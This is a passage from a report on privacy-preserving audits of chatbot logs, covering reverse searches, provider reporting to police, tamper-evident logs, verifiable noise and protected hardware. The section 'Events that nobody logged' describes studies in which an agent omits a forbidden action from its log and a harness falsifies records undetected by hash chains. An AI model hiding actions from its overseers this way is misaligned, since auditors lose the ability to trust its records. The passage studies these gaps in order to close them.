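| Thyroid disease | 3,772 | 47.5% | 8.7% | 31% |

The low shares for the two medical datasets show how a few mistakes about normal records can outnumber the real anomalies. The mammography data contained only 75 anomalies. These figures also measure agreement with the statistical definition of an anomaly, not success at finding fraud or disease.

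Asif and colleagues say their work solves the problem Kearns and colleagues left open. It does so for targets that stand out statistically, but the people an auditor needs to find may not stand out. If 4,000 users had similar conversations about misoprostol, and β were about 1,000, those conversations would count as normal, so the method would protect the affected users and fail to find them. But someone who asked about a very rare disease would lose protection despite having done nothing wrong.

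Asif and colleagues justify weaker protection with examples such as bank fraud, terrorism and malignant tumours, where the purpose of the search is to find the unusual case. *DPOAD* (2022), a system that lets outside analysts look for anomalies, similarly gains accuracy by reducing the privacy of unusual records. Asif and colleagues also mention an alternative, tailored differential privacy, which can give outliers more protection when a custodian publishes counts by category. This usually suits an interaction log better, because users with unusual lives are the easiest to recognise.

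## Opening individual records

Some reviews need the record itself, and how much privacy this costs depends largely on what the searcher knows at the start.

### Three ways to reach a record

An incident search starts from a known event. For example, a user complains about an answer, and the custodian opens that conversation to see what went wrong. An account search starts from a known person and returns what they wrote. Question E, whether a named person asked about misoprostol, is an account search. A description search starts from a description of a kind of conversation and returns every account that matches, as in question D. Lawyers call this a reverse search, because the police search first and find a suspect afterwards.

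| Search | Starts from | Conversations searched | People in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | A reported conversation | One user's | Usually the person who complained |
| Account | A name or account number | One user's | Someone the searcher already had in mind |
| Description | Words, a subject or a time | Everyone's | Anyone who matches |

An account search can be very intrusive because it may expose years of the target's conversations. But police who want one normally have to tell a judge why they chose that person, and they learn nothing about other people's accounts. A description search, such as one for everyone who mentioned misoprostol, answers question E for all 1,000,000 users at once with almost no effort per person, so it comes closest to a surveillance oracle. It can also produce suspects when police had none.

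Such searches are easiest to justify in an emergency when nobody knows whom to look for. Suppose a school receives an anonymous bomb threat for the next morning that a chatbot apparently polished. The police have no name to put in a warrant, but the provider could search the last day's replies for the exact text and would probably find one account. Hardly any innocent user would match. The same emergency would be a much weaker justification for a search for everyone who asked about explosives that month, because it would return chemistry students and novelists.

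Warning the 4,000 users who received unsafe dosage advice also requires a description search in response to a danger to life. This search is easier to defend than the bomb search because only the people on the list need to receive the results. When the results go to the police, someone independent should review the search afterwards, since an official who wants a list has a reason to call the matter urgent.

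### How providers search their own logs

Providers run description searches all the time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that examine users' messages and behaviour for signs of violence and other breaches of its rules. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, including relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the account or pass it on for further investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not stated a target, a method and a time.

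Anthropic has a safety version of Clio whose results can be traced back to accounts. Employees using the research version can't access raw conversations, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, but the safety version relies on a rule about who may look to protect users.

Reviews on this scale produce mistakes. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. That 11% is not an error rate for threats of violence, because the bans cover every kind of breach, including use from unsupported countries. But a wrong report to the police is much harder to undo than a wrong ban, which can be reversed on appeal.

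Some reports to law enforcement clearly help. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a Florida case in which OpenAI told the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Local police found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. OpenAI has not said how often it makes such reports, so we can't tell from one success how many were justified.

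### What governments request

OpenAI (2026) publishes its conditions for responding to government requests for user data. US authorities need a subpoena, court order or warrant to get details such as a user's name and payment information, and a warrant or its equivalent to get conversations. The request must specify the records and the period, and unambiguously identify the account. OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional.

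OpenAI may disclose data without a court's involvement in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The officer requesting the data must explain the emergency, why there is no time for legal process and how the data would help. The listed conditions don't include identifying the account, so the policy doesn't seem to rule out a search by description in an emergency, though its ordinary rules would.

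Government demands are rising quickly from a low base. The latest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. "Content" means conversations and files, and "non-content" means account details.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
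| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Content requests to OpenAI rose elevenfold from the 13 reported for late 2024, but they are still few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts and granted one of ten emergency requests. That could mean that it screens emergency requests strictly or that most of them were weak. The table also leaves out national security demands, which US companies may publish only as a range. OpenAI's range for the same period was 0 to 249, and Anthropic's for all of 2024 was 0 to 99.

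These counts don't separate account searches from description searches, so a warrant that described a prompt and matched one user would be counted the same way as a warrant that named her. They also leave out most of what providers report on their own initiative. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, about 160 times the number of government requests in the table for that period.

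### Warrants that describe a prompt or a place

In October 2025 *Forbes* reported the first known US warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. A suspect in a child abuse investigation had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts, including a harmless question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The agent knew the wording of the prompts, so the warrant's description was narrow.

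Police have used search engine records in the same way. After an arson attack killed five members of a family in Denver in 2020, police obtained a warrant for Google's records of users who had searched for the address. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not approve such warrants in general.

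The US Supreme Court ruled on a different kind of reverse search in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in 2019. Police used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a certain area at a certain time, and Google's data led them to Okello Chatrie.

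The court held by six votes to three that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the court reached this conclusion even though the police had asked for only two hours of data, and despite the third-party doctrine, under which people can lose protection for information they give to a company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's opinion that users don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data.

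The police therefore need a valid warrant for this kind of data, but nobody yet knows what makes a geofence warrant valid. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority left lower courts to decide whether this warrant met the constitutional requirements of probable cause (good reason to expect evidence in what the police will search) and particularity (a specific description of what they may search and take). Description searches make both hard to meet, because almost everyone whose data the company searches is innocent.

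*Chatrie* does not settle whether the same rule covers prompts. Kagan's reasoning seems to apply, since typing a question into a chatbot is ordinary and reveals a person's thoughts more directly than their location does. A court could still distinguish a message someone chose to write from a location their phone recorded. The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government and those acting for it, so it doesn't normally stop a provider from searching its own log. *Chatrie* also doesn't decide what a party to a civil lawsuit can demand, such as the 20 million ChatGPT logs the publishers demanded.

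### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the account's owner had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI closed the account and did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

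According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an account by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but their leaders decided against it. Edelson also cites OpenAI's explanation that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the June account to the police. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

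Survivors and victims' families sued OpenAI in California, and the province of British Columbia filed its own California suit in September. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the attack. OpenAI had refused the province's request for the shooter's conversations. The company argued that the families' cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

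Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, describes another defence that OpenAI raised on 7 December. OpenAI said that, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, it had no legal duty to warn the police. It added that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures may help defend the model's replies, but so many refusals are also considerable evidence that something was wrong.

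The parties also disputed whether the public could read the conversations. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep them all sealed, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She noted that the press had already published many of them, and that ChatGPT's replies to someone who called herself a minor with mental health problems were central to the case. The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, which the parties could propose to keep sealed.

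OpenAI had relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of people's electronic communications, but Corley ruled that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI cites a section of the same Act when it promises to preserve data for investigators. If other courts went further and held that the Act doesn't cover chatbots at all, users would lose an important limit on what providers may disclose.

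### Whether providers should have to call the police

Many people concluded from the shooting that the law should require providers to report serious threats. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal site, makes this case and proposes that experts screen conversations first, so that the police become involved only when necessary. It accepts that a mandate might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it is unclear whether a threat is credible and imminent. A legal duty would at least stop a company from quietly raising its own threshold for reporting.

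The duty would help only if its threshold were low enough. Soon after the shooting, the Lethbridge Herald (2026) quoted Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor, as saying a legal standard would probably not "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI already had. If so, a reporting law would not have changed the decision in June 2025.

Others concluded that police reporting is the wrong remedy. The law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that companies should instead be open about how they handle such cases. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warns against simply making companies monitor and report private conversations, and would regulate the design choices that let chatbots respond badly.

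The known facts give little support for searching more widely. OpenAI's system had found the account, and people had read the conversations. The failures were in deciding what to do next and in detecting her second account. There is a reasonable case for lowering the threshold for police referrals, but that would also mean referring more people who aren't planning violence. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning violence, and the provider refers 90 of them to the police along with one in every 100,000 of the others. The police would receive about 1,090 names, and 92% of those people would not be planning violence.

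Canada's government introduced a broader bill, Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026. According to the law firm Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), it would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission to enforce it. paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that chatbot companies would have a duty to act responsibly and need protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

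The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that a vague duty backed by large penalties would push companies to report doubtful cases, which could give the police private conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. This is an advocacy group's reading of the bill, but the worry about incentives is sound if companies face penalties for missing an attack and none for reporting an innocent person. A clear threshold for reporting would reduce the problem, as would published figures on how many people each company refers and how many of those referrals the police find justified. In the letter, O'Leary promised transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police, but TechSpot noted six months later that the company had not said how often it makes them.

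### Keys held by several parties

Rules about access depend on people following them, but encryption can make some searches impossible unless several parties agree. *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) describes such a system, designed for a search by description that the FBI had already carried out. To find a gang of bank robbers, the FBI had obtained lists of the phones near three banks at the times of the robberies. One phone was on all three lists and led to a robber, but the FBI also received the numbers of about 150,000 bystanders.

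Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, explain how several agencies can find the match without seeing the other numbers:

1. A repository stores each list in encrypted form, locked with the keys of all the agencies. The encryption is random, so the same phone number looks different each time it appears.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a new layer with a temporary key. The new kind of encryption has no randomness, so once every agency has finished, the same number has the same code on every list.
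3. The agencies compare the codes and find those that appear on all the lists.
4. They use their temporary keys to decrypt only those codes.

This works because the agencies can add and remove their layers in any order. In the second kind of encryption, an agency raises a number to the power of its secret key, divides by a fixed prime and keeps the remainder. With the phone number 5, the keys 3 and 7, and the prime 23, both orders give the same code:

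```
key 3, then key 7:   5³ → 10,   10⁷ → 14
key 7, then key 3:   5⁷ → 17,   17³ → 14
```

Real keys are too large to guess. If the agencies find many more matches than they expected, any one of them can delete its temporary key so that nobody learns any names. In the 2016 tests, three servers processed 150,000 encrypted entries in 10.5 minutes, compared with nearly two hours for the original version.

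The same method could search an interaction log for an account that meets several conditions. Suppose a blackmailer sends three messages, and the police think each was drafted on the chat service in the ten minutes before it was sent. If 1% of the 1,000,000 users are active in any such period, a list of the accounts active before each message would have 10,000 entries. If the three lists are independent, only about one innocent user would be on all of them by chance, and a fourth message would reduce that to 0.01. But if all three messages were sent at 9 p.m., many of the same people would be online each time. If half the people on each list are also on the next, about 2,500 innocent users would match all three. The agencies should therefore check how much the conditions overlap before they decrypt anything.

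With a single provider, the encryption protects users from the agencies but not from the provider, which can already read the log. The provider could also compare the lists itself and hand over only the match. Splitting the keys still helps, because no agency can search alone and each can count how often the others search. But the method works whether the reason for a search is good or bad. It could find women who live in a certain county, asked about misoprostol and travelled out of state the following week, because that search also combines several conditions. Preventing such a search depends on whether at least one key holder would refuse.

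### How a request can expose an informant

The choice of which records to open can also harm someone who isn't in them. Suppose an engineer at the chat service tells a regulator that one team knew about the dosage error before release. The next day the regulator demands that team's test logs. The company never sees the tip, but if only three people knew about the problem, it can make a good guess at who talked.

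Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, apply differential privacy to this problem. The data to protect are the reports that an auditor receives, and the published answer is the sequence of targets that the auditor chooses. They set ε to 0 and use δ as the measure of protection, and they assume that the organisation knows everything except whether a particular report exists. For any test it might apply to the auditor's choices,

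```
chance of detecting a real report  ≤  chance of a false alarm  +  δ
```

If a company thinks the engineer is as likely to have reported it as not, then with δ = 0.1 it could raise its chance of guessing correctly from 50% to at most 55%.

An obvious way to achieve this is to pick a target at random most of the time, and otherwise pick the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that this can never beat purely random choice by more than δ, however many reports arrive. They instead add noise to a running count of the reports about each target, choose the target with the highest noisy count and restart its count after the audit. For an auditor who makes 12 monthly choices between two teams with δ = 0.1, their formula gives these results for the first month:

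| Reports about team A, with none about team B | Chance that the auditor chooses team A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | More than 99% |

If the choice were mostly random, the auditor would select team A at most 60% of the time, even with 20 reports. But the first row shows that protecting a lone informant this way means her report hardly changes what the auditor does. Any larger effect would also give the company more evidence about her. Many serious problems come to light through one person, so a regulator with a single credible and urgent tip may have to act on it and protect the informant in other ways, such as through laws against retaliation.

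Richter and Kusner tested the method only in simulations, because they could not obtain data from real audits. The protection weakens if one person files several reports, and it assumes that the auditor keeps the reports secret. Richter and Kusner warn that an overly narrow audit can still reveal an informant's identity. Even if the regulator used a noisy count to choose which team to audit, it would undo the protection by asking only for the test result that the informant had mentioned. It would be safer to request the same broad set of test logs from every team it audits and look for that result among them.

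## Checking that the log is complete and the answers are true

An auditor who receives only counts and summaries has to trust the custodian, which may be the company under investigation. If the provider reports 400 affected users instead of 4,000, the error could have entered at three points:

| What the auditor needs to know | How a custodian could cheat |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the log since the conversations took place? | Replace unsafe doses with safe ones |
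| Does the log contain every conversation? | Leave out most of the unsafe ones |
| Did the custodian compute the answer the way it says it did? | Count only the worst overdoses, or blame a low figure on privacy noise |

### Detecting changes to the log

A hash function turns any text into a short code, called a hash. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. A hash chain uses these codes to link the entries in a log. For four entries, with H as the hash function, the custodian computes

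```
C1 = H(entry 1)
C2 = H(C1, entry 2)
C3 = H(C2, entry 3)
C4 = H(C3, entry 4)
```

and publishes C4. If it later changes the dose in entry 2, then C2, C3 and C4 all change, and the new C4 no longer matches the published one. But an auditor who wants to check only entry 2 also needs entries 3 and 4, which is slow for a long log and exposes other people's conversations.

A Merkle tree solves this by combining the hashes in pairs:

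```
A    = H( H(entry 1), H(entry 2) )
B    = H( H(entry 3), H(entry 4) )
root = H( A, B )
```

For a log of four entries stored in a hash tree, the custodian publishes the root, a single hash that depends on all four. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the custodian gives the auditor entry 2, the hash of entry 1, and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the published one, without seeing the other three entries. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that such a proof takes about 3 KB for a log of 80 million entries, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. *Right to History* (2026) reports that similar trees already protect billions of website security certificates.

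An auditor who guesses an entry's exact text can still confirm the guess by checking it against the hash, so the custodian should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

The custodian has to publish a root before the dosage error comes to light, because a root computed afterward can't prove what the log contained earlier. The custodian also has to publish each root where everyone can see it. Otherwise, it could keep two versions of the log and show them to different auditors. Crosby and Wallach give a short proof that the log has only gained entries between an earlier root and a later one.

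Their tree can also prove that search results are complete. Suppose the service labels each conversation about medicines when saving it, and also labels every branch of the tree that leads to one. The custodian can then hand over all the labelled conversations, and the auditor can confirm that none of the omitted branches has a label. A similar proof shows that the custodian deleted only entries that were due for deletion, so a tamper-evident log doesn't have to keep conversations forever.

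But the custodian has to choose the kinds of label when it creates the log, so it can't add one for unsafe misoprostol doses after discovering the error. Crosby and Wallach also assume that whoever submits an entry labels it correctly, and in a chat service that would be the provider's own software.

### Events that nobody logged

Hashes can't reveal a conversation that was never logged. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent took only permitted actions. In the other, it also took a forbidden action and left it out of its log. The logs, hashes and signatures are identical in both cases, so an auditor can't use them to determine which history occurred. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

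In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose false records written by a coding agent's harness, the software that calls tools for the model and writes the log. They made the harness omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. Omissions can also happen without tampering. An unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model because it doesn't record replies that it rejects.

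A second record from outside the harness worked much better. Dai and colleagues separately logged the traffic between the harness and the model, and compared the two records in both directions. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

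A second record helps only if the party under investigation doesn't control it. When an agent acts on the outside world, another organisation may have such a record. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The auditor knows that something is missing, although a person using the account could have sent the fourth email.

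*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that outside services issue receipts for what agents do on them. But if an agent has no receipts, it may have done nothing, or it may have used services that don't issue them.

### Receipts and test conversations

Besides the service, usually only the user sees a conversation with an ordinary chatbot. With each reply, the service could send the user's app a signed receipt committing it to log the conversation. The app would later request a Merkle proof that the log contains the entry. If the custodian couldn't provide one, the receipt would be evidence of the omission. If 1% of conversations were missing, checking 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The app should check automatically for every user, because a custodian that knew which users checked could omit other people's conversations without being caught.

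Receipts create a privacy risk because a receipt that proves to a regulator that a conversation took place also proves it to a partner or prosecutor who finds it on the user's phone. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable chatbot transcripts, makes it a goal that nobody can later deny a conversation. For someone who asked about misoprostol where abortion is a crime, being able to deny the conversation may matter more than helping an audit. The app could reduce this risk by deleting the receipt after a successful check.

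Alternatively, the auditor could keep copies of conversations from test accounts, like those it could use to check whether warnings arrive, and demand proof that the conversations are in the log. Real users would not have to keep copies. The provider must not be able to recognise the test accounts, and the auditor needs enough of them to be likely to detect a small omission.

Planted conversations can also expose other users, as in the attack on Clio. The custodian should therefore give the auditor only differentially private answers, because planting conversations can't weaken their privacy guarantee.

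These checks can disprove a claim more easily than confirm it. One genuine receipt without a matching entry shows that the log is incomplete, but even thousands of successful checks leave some chance that an unchecked conversation is missing.

### Proving that the noise is random

Even with a complete log, privacy noise gives a dishonest custodian an excuse for a wrong count, which Biswas and Cormode (2022) call "a perfect alibi" in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*. Suppose a regulator steps in if more than 500 people are affected in a week, and the true number is 520. With noise at ε = 0.1, an honest custodian has about a 7% chance of publishing a figure below 500. A dishonest custodian can raise that chance to 75% by secretly drawing the noise 20 times and publishing the lowest result. The regulator can't ask to see the noise, because subtracting it would reveal the exact count.

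Their solution is for the custodian and the auditor to generate the noise together, in a way that hides it from the auditor:

1. The custodian picks a series of secret bits, each 0 or 1, and sends the auditor a commitment to each. A commitment is a code that hides a value but prevents the sender from changing it later. The custodian also proves that each hidden value is 0 or 1.
2. For each bit, the two parties toss a public coin. Each commits to a random number before either reveals theirs, and the sum decides the toss, so neither can control it.
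3. Wherever the coin shows 1, the custodian flips its secret bit.
4. The custodian adds the number of 1s to the true count and publishes the total.

With four bits, the result might be:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian's secret choice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bit used as noise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The noise is 3, which is 1 more than the average of 2. The custodian chose all 1s to push the count up, but this couldn't bias the noise, because a fair coin decided whether each bit was kept or flipped. The auditor sees the coins but not the custodian's bits, so it can't work out the noise. A real count needs far more bits, and halving ε requires four times as many.

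The auditor can check the total without opening any commitment, because multiplying commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden values. In Biswas and Cormode's design, users also commit to their own data, so the auditor can check the users' values and the noise in one step. For a million users, the computations took about 19 seconds in total, not counting network delays.

The custodian can still quit if it dislikes the coin tosses. The auditor would notice, and shouldn't allow a restart without a good reason, since repeated attempts would again let the custodian choose the noise.

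For the dosage error, the main weakness is the data going into the count. A user may not know that the answer she received was unsafe, so the custodian's software has to decide whether to count her as a 0 or a 1. If it wrongly classified 3,600 of the 4,000 affected users as 0, the protocol would still confirm that the custodian had added the values correctly, even though the total omitted those 3,600 users.

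### Running the calculation on protected hardware

To check the classification, the auditor needs to know which program read the conversations. A trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a computer, can prove which program it is running and hide data from the machine's operator. The proof, called an attestation, is a statement signed with a key inside the processor.

Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a system that Google uses to study data from people's devices. One example sorts transcripts from its Recorder app by topic:

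1. The device encrypts the data and attaches a policy that lists which programs may process it and how much privacy noise they must add.
2. A key service, itself running on protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to programs that the policy allows.
3. A language model classifies each upload separately, inside the protected hardware.
4. Another program counts the results and adds noise, and only the noisy figures leave.

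Outsiders can inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the approved programs. Google must also record the key service's software and every policy in a public log, and devices upload nothing without proof that it has done so. The key service counts how often each upload has contributed to a result. Google can't reset that count without also destroying the decryption keys, so it can't secretly exceed the privacy budget.

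These checks protect users from Google, but they don't show that Google's statistics are correct. The policy doesn't fix the language model's prompt, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever the prompt is. The operator can also add fake uploads, and could presumably leave real ones out. An auditor investigating the dosage error would therefore need a policy that also fixes the definition of an unsafe answer and the root of the log's Merkle tree. The regulator could write the program, and the provider could inspect it to make sure it released only noisy counts. The attestation would then show that this program produced the answer from that log.

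This setup could also run more complex analyses, and Cheu and colleagues hope to add private clustering like Urania's. But the provider would still hold a readable copy of the log unless the chatbot itself ran on protected hardware.

The hardware also has weaknesses. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker is independent of the operator, and acknowledge that encrypted file sizes, program timing and memory use can leak information. Researchers disclosed a more direct attack in October 2025, according to the cybersecurity news site The Hacker News (2025). For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Because the memory encryption always turns the same data at the same location into the same encrypted value, they could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys.

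Researchers extracted the key that the attestations rely on from Intel servers, which let them pass off an unprotected computer as a protected one. They also extracted a signing key from a program protected by AMD's technology, which Google's system uses.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope, so customers have to trust whoever houses the machine. This is a problem for an audit because the provider may house the server and have a reason to cheat. Moving the server to an independent data centre would help, as long as the people there had no stake in the result and no interest in the conversations.

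### Scoring an agent's actions under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers without being able to read them. For example, they can add an encrypted 2 to an encrypted 3 and return an encrypted 5, which only the key holder can open.

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SealCall, a system that lets an outside auditor check an AI agent's actions before they happen. Software under the user's control turns the task, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The auditor calculates how closely the list resembles known unsafe actions without decrypting it. The user's software then decrypts the resulting scores and blocks the action if the highest score exceeds a threshold.

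On 1,252 test cases, SealCall had a mean F1 score of 0.840 and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe actions. Each encrypted calculation took 0.176 seconds in a typical setup, and encryption didn't change any of the decisions the researchers compared. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, had an F1 of 0.913 on the same data.

SealCall was much worse at detecting what the user had authorised. The researchers used four versions of each of 80 scenarios, keeping the proposed action the same but changing details such as the permitted recipient. SealCall did not get all four versions right in any scenario.

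SealCall's privacy guarantee assumes that the auditor follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn what it can along the way. An auditor that broke the protocol could return a false score, and SealCall could not detect this. In an investigation of a provider, the greater danger would be the provider itself. It would choose which actions to submit, prepare the numbers and decrypt the results, so it could leave out harmful actions. SealCall is therefore better suited to a company that wants outside help with its own agents than to a regulator that doubts the company's records.

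### Services without readable logs

A provider could run its chatbot entirely on protected hardware and keep no log that its staff can read. Apple and Meta have already put language models on such hardware, and Cheu and colleagues note that these services differ in how much outsiders can inspect. If the dosage error occurred in a service that kept no conversations, nobody could identify the 4,000 affected users by searching old conversations.

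An auditor could still check which program was running and confirm that it didn't save conversations. If the provider had kept the faulty model, the auditor could also test it. If 30 of 1,000 test questions produced an unsafe dose, the true rate for similar questions would probably be between 2% and 4%. To estimate how many people were affected, the auditor would need to know how many had asked. The service could publish noisy weekly counts of questions about medicines, but only if it had set them up before the error.

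The users' phones may still have the conversations. The provider could send search D to every phone as an app update, and each phone could warn its owner without telling anyone else. Phones could also submit encrypted answers to a system like Google's, which would give the regulator a noisy count for question A. People who had deleted their history would get no warning unless the provider warned everyone.

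A search that runs on every phone could also look for other things and report what it finds. Before the provider sends out the search's code, outsiders should be able to inspect it and confirm that it reports nothing that identifies the phone's owner.

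## Who approves queries and who watches the auditors

Cryptography and protected hardware can show that a search followed the rules, but people have to write the rules and decide who may search. Before opening an interaction log to auditors, an institution needs to settle:

- who may ask questions, and for what purposes
- who approves each query
- who holds the privacy budget that all the askers share
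- how long the custodian keeps the log
- who reviews the queries afterwards

For the dosage error, a regulator's medical staff might have standing permission to run aggregate queries such as A and B, but need approval each time they want to read transcripts. The approver shouldn't report to the person asking or have a stake in the answer.

### One budget for several regulators

Suppose medicines regulators in all 27 EU countries ask how many users the dosage error affected each week. The custodian gives each regulator a separate budget and its own copy of the figures, with fresh noise at ε = 0.1. Each regulator's recorded total is only 0.1, but if they pool their copies, the combined ε is 2.7. A well-informed snoop who starts out 50% certain about one user could then become up to 94% certain, compared with at most 52.5% from a single copy. Averaging the 27 copies also cuts the standard deviation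 of the noise from 14 to less than 3, which makes the figures more precise than anyone approved.

A promise not to share is hard to rely on because regulators in different countries often work together. The custodian could instead calculate the series once and send everyone the same numbers, which keeps the total ε at 0.1. This only works if someone sees all the requests and notices when two are for the same thing.

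Separate budgets are safe if each one covers different people. If every regulator asks only about its own country's residents, and the custodian assigns each user to a single country, one user's data can affect only one regulator's answers. This is no longer true when a country's medicines regulator and its data protection authority ask about the same residents, or when a researcher asks about the whole EU.

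An independent body could hold the shared budget without seeing any conversations, because it needs only the list of queries and the ε of each. Software like Google's key service, which counts how often each upload contributes to a result, could enforce the limit. The provider is the obvious alternative because it computes the answers, but if it were under investigation, it could use up the budget on harmless questions and then tell the regulator that nothing is left.

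The budget holder could also set fixed shares. With a total ε of 1, it might give regulators 0.5 and researchers 0.2, and keep 0.3 for unforeseen questions. If each weekly series uses 0.1, the reserve would cover three more. Fixed shares also help keep investigations confidential, because an asker who sees only their own balance can't tell that someone else has started one.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

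Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, designed their own studies of how people use Claude. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's usage data.

Anthropic chose partners with expertise it lacked, and with whom it already had a relationship. The procedure, as Anthropic sets it out in the appendix, went as follows:

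1. Each group wrote a proposal and a set of questions for Claude to answer about every conversation. Anthropic's researchers helped with the technical wording.
2. Anthropic ran the questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, so that the group could see real output and revise its questions.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version.
4. Anthropic ran the study on its own servers. The researchers never ran queries themselves or saw a conversation.
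5. Anthropic staff read every cluster description before sharing it and redacted or removed some of them.
6. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a draft.

The contracts allowed Anthropic to object on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its method.

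| Group | Subject | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people divide work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33% | 3.85% |
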